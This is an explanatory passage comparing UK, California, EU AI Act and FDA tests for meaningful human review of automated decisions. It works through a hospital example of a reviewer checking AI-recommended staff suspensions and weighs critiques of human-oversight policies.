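UK organisations can now make most significant decisions without human review, provided they inform the people affected and let them respond, contest the decision and ask for a person to intervene. The rules are stricter for sensitive data, including health data. The ICO's *What is ADM?* (2026), part of its draft guidance on automated decision-making, gives the example of a hospital that uses software to sort incoming patients by urgency. An unconscious patient can't consent to this, so unless another exception applies, the hospital needs a nurse to actually make the decision.

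In *Meaningful human involvement*, part of a report on recruitment, the ICO asks whether a person can influence a decision before it takes effect and has the "authority, discretion and competence" to alter it. Most employers believed that their tools only supported human decisions, but the ICO found evidence that they were using the tools to make solely automated ones.

In one of the ICO's case studies, a tool rates candidates red, amber or green. The hiring manager can open every candidate's answers and is trained to review all the scores, but concentrates on the green candidates and only glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO treats the red candidates' rejections as solely automated. The manager had the training, the evidence and presumably the authority, but did not consider those candidates.

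The ICO therefore looks at each person's case rather than at the process as a whole. This is a problem for organisations that want reviewers to concentrate on difficult cases. If Helen studies only the suspensions that the AI marks as doubtful, the others may count as solely automated decisions. The hospital can still choose that arrangement, but it has to provide the legal safeguards for the cases she skips.

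Designing or configuring a tool doesn't count as human review either, because it happens long before the tool assesses anyone. For the same reason, Helen could not satisfy the test by approving in advance every suspension that follows a certain pattern.

The ICO consulted on its draft guidance until 29 May 2026, according to Burges Salmon's *Automated decision-making*. A court could still read the Act differently from the ICO.

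### California's three-part definition

California's rules cover technology that replaces human decision-making or "substantially" replaces it, which means that a business uses the output without human involvement. Faegre Drinker's *CPPA Approves Regulations on Automated Decisionmaking Technology* (2025) quotes the definition of involvement. The reviewer must:

- know how to interpret the output and use it to make the decision
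- review and analyse the output, along with any other information relevant to the decision
- have the authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis

This is the most practical definition because each part suggests something to check. The second part is hard to meet. If Helen reads the AI's report on the pharmacist but not the pharmacist's explanation, she has not reviewed all the relevant information. An approver whose role blocks access to the record that decides the case, as David's does with the personnel file, would also have trouble meeting it.

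The regulations took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the California Office of Administrative Law's *Notice of Approval of Regulatory Action* (2025). Businesses already using the technology for significant decisions have until 1 January 2027 to comply with the requirements specific to it. Significant decisions are those about lending, housing, education, employment or health care. With some exceptions, if humans are not sufficiently involved in these decisions, a business must assess the risks, notify people in advance, let them opt out, and explain the technology's logic on request.

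An earlier draft would also have covered a score that a reviewer uses as a primary factor in a significant decision, according to SHRM, an association for human resources professionals. The California Privacy Protection Agency (CPPA) narrowed the definition after criticism. Its *Final Statement of Reasons and Updated Informative Digest* shows that the agency also removed language from the risk assessment rules about evaluating the need for human involvement.

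If a loan officer reads every file but refuses nearly everyone with a low score, that review could take the lender outside California's rules. The credit agency's score could still count as an automated decision in the EU under the SCHUFA ruling.

### Oversight as a duty under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act requires human oversight for every "high-risk" system, whoever makes the final decision. High-risk uses include recruitment, managing workers, credit scoring and emergency patient triage. An AI that recommends suspending staff would probably count as high-risk. The one that isolates computers probably wouldn't, because the Act's introductory text excludes tools used only for cybersecurity from the safety components of critical infrastructure.

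Article 14 tells providers, the companies that develop these systems or sell them under their own name, what their design must make possible. The people overseeing a system must be able to:

- understand its abilities and limits, and notice when it malfunctions
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output
- stop the system safely

Article 26 requires organisations that use the systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support those people. The organisations must also keep any logs they control for at least six months.

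The requirement on automation bias is the least convincing, because even doctors trained to judge AI output critically did worse when the AI's advice was flawed. A provider could warn about automation bias on every screen without helping anyone catch a mistake.

The Act is more specific about remote biometric identification, such as finding a person in a crowd by their face. Nobody may act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified it. The system's log must identify them. EU or national law can waive the two-person rule as disproportionate for police, border, migration and asylum work, including some settings where a false match could do the most harm.

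The Act doesn't specify whether the second person may see the first person's answer. If so, the two checks may be no more independent than the nurses' double checks of medicines.

None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force on 27 July, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* (2026). Leaseurope, a trade association for the leasing industry, gives the new start dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into products. Until then, Helen's hospital would mainly have to consider the GDPR and national law.

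### When a clinician can review the basis

Under US law, whether software counts as a medical device can depend partly on human review. Since 2016, software that advises health professionals has not counted as a device if it meets several conditions. One is that professionals can "independently review the basis" of its recommendations, so that they don't have to rely primarily on the software. Software that analyses medical images doesn't qualify, even if it explains its recommendations well.

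The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) interprets these conditions in its guidance *Clinical Decision Support Software*, which it revised in January 2026. A developer should explain the software's purpose, the information it needs, how its method works and what evidence supports it. If a program recommends an antibiotic, for example, the doctor should be able to see which test results it used and whether any were missing.

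The 2022 version expected software to offer a choice of options. Under the revision, the FDA doesn't intend to enforce the device rules against software that gives a single recommendation if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. This avoids showing users bad alternatives, but it also means the developer has already judged that only one choice is reasonable.

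The FDA's test covers what a clinician can review, while the ICO would also check whether the reviewer actually reviewed it. This difference matters because people often ignore evidence they could open. The FDA's guidance is also one of the few legal texts here to deal with time, as it recognises that urgency can prevent a proper review.

### Turning the tests into settings

The hospital could translate the tests into the following arrangements for Helen:

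| Test | Where it appears | What the hospital could do |
|---|---|---|
| Competence | AI Act, ICO, California | **Role:** require recent training on employment cases and the AI's known errors |
| Authority | AI Act, ICO, California | **Role:** let Helen reject or change a suspension without her manager's consent |
| Access to the basis | California, FDA | **Screen:** show the computer logs and the pharmacist's explanation beside the AI's reasons |
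| Time | FDA, for urgent decisions | **Record:** log the length of her queue and when she opened and decided each case |
| Influence before the decision takes effect | ICO | **Role:** give only approvers permission to start a suspension, so the AI can't |
| Consideration of each person | ICO | **Record:** save the evidence she opened and her reason for each decision |

These settings would give the hospital better evidence of real review, but a court might still not accept it. A permission listed in the role table also doesn't prove that the reviewer has real authority. If Helen's manager criticises her every time she rejects a recommendation, she has little power to reject them, even though the system lets her.

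The *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) is more detailed than any of the laws. It is meant for EU institutions to assess themselves, so it isn't a test of legal compliance. It suggests that reviewers have a maximum workload for each shift, do no other tasks during oversight, and be able to halt the whole system without fear of reprisal. It also recommends hiding sensitive data that they don't need.

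### Why adding a person may not be enough

The EDPS's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) explains how oversight can fail even when the rules provide for it. Between 2014 and 2019, Poland's employment service used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three groups that received different levels of support. The official rules let advisers override it, but they had heavy workloads and little guidance, and some local managers discouraged or banned overrides because they feared scrutiny from above. The official rules alone would not have revealed these limits on the advisers' authority.

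The EDPS adopts four conditions for effective oversight from earlier research. The reviewer needs a way to intervene, the relevant information, the freedom to override the system, and "fitting intentions", meaning a commitment to reducing the risks to the people affected. None of the legal definitions above includes a test for the reviewer's intentions.

A reviewer's intentions can matter a great deal. The EDPS describes an EU study of 1,400 professionals in recruitment and lending. Some received advice from an AI designed to be fair, and others from one that was not. They were no more likely to follow the fair advice than the unfair advice, and they tended to put their company's interests ahead of fairness. Helen might likewise approve a doubtful suspension because she thinks the hospital wants to look tough on data theft, and more time or a better screen would not change that.

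In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green argues that such policies can do harm. Green examined 41 policies and found that they relied on reviewers for tasks that evidence suggests people can't do reliably, such as spotting an algorithm's mistakes. The policies can then legitimise a flawed system, because an agency can cite human oversight instead of showing that the system is fit for use. When something goes wrong, the agency or the supplier can blame the reviewer.

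Before agencies adopt an algorithm, Green would require them to justify using one at all and to provide evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public would then have a say in whether to approve the algorithm. Levitina (2024) makes a related criticism in *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act*, arguing that EU law does too little to address the quality of oversight and the overseer's place in governance.

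There are several replies to Green:

- **People can have other purposes in the process.** Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) argue in *Humans in the Loop* that a person may be there to take responsibility or to protect someone's dignity, as well as to correct errors. The pharmacist may value a hearing with Helen even if she is no more accurate than the AI. But lawmakers then need to say which purpose they have in mind, because a good listener may be a poor error-checker.
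- **Some reviewers do catch errors.** The child welfare workers in Allegheny County often noticed when a risk score was too low. This supports testing each arrangement rather than assuming that all human review fails.
- **Institutions can plan for weak reviewers.** The EDPS describes a proposal by Laux (2023) to build distrust into the system, for example by rotating overseers, having several people decide, and publishing tests of how well oversight works. This accepts much of Green's diagnosis but keeps human review as one safeguard among several.

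Green's criticism applies most strongly to laws that relax other duties when a person is involved. A Californian business can avoid notices and opt-outs by adding a qualified reviewer, so it has a reason to add one even if the reviewer improves nothing. The AI Act is less open to this criticism because providers of high-risk systems must also meet requirements on accuracy, data quality and risk management. In its non-binding checklist, the EDPS also advises organisations not to deploy a system that needs frequent human intervention to avoid harm.

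None of these laws sets a minimum rate at which reviewers must catch the AI's errors, or specifically requires organisations to measure that rate. Suppose the AI recommends 100 suspensions, ten of them wrong. Helen is well trained, has full authority, sees all the evidence and spends 20 minutes on each case, but she catches only two of the ten errors. She could still pass every test in the table.

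The EDPS checklist suggests measuring the error detection rate, inserting simulated anomalies, and auditing a sample of decisions with different outcomes. The hospital could test Helen on old suspension cases in which later investigations established the truth. If she approved most of the wrong suspensions, the hospital would have good reason not to rely on her review, even if a regulator would count it as meaningful.
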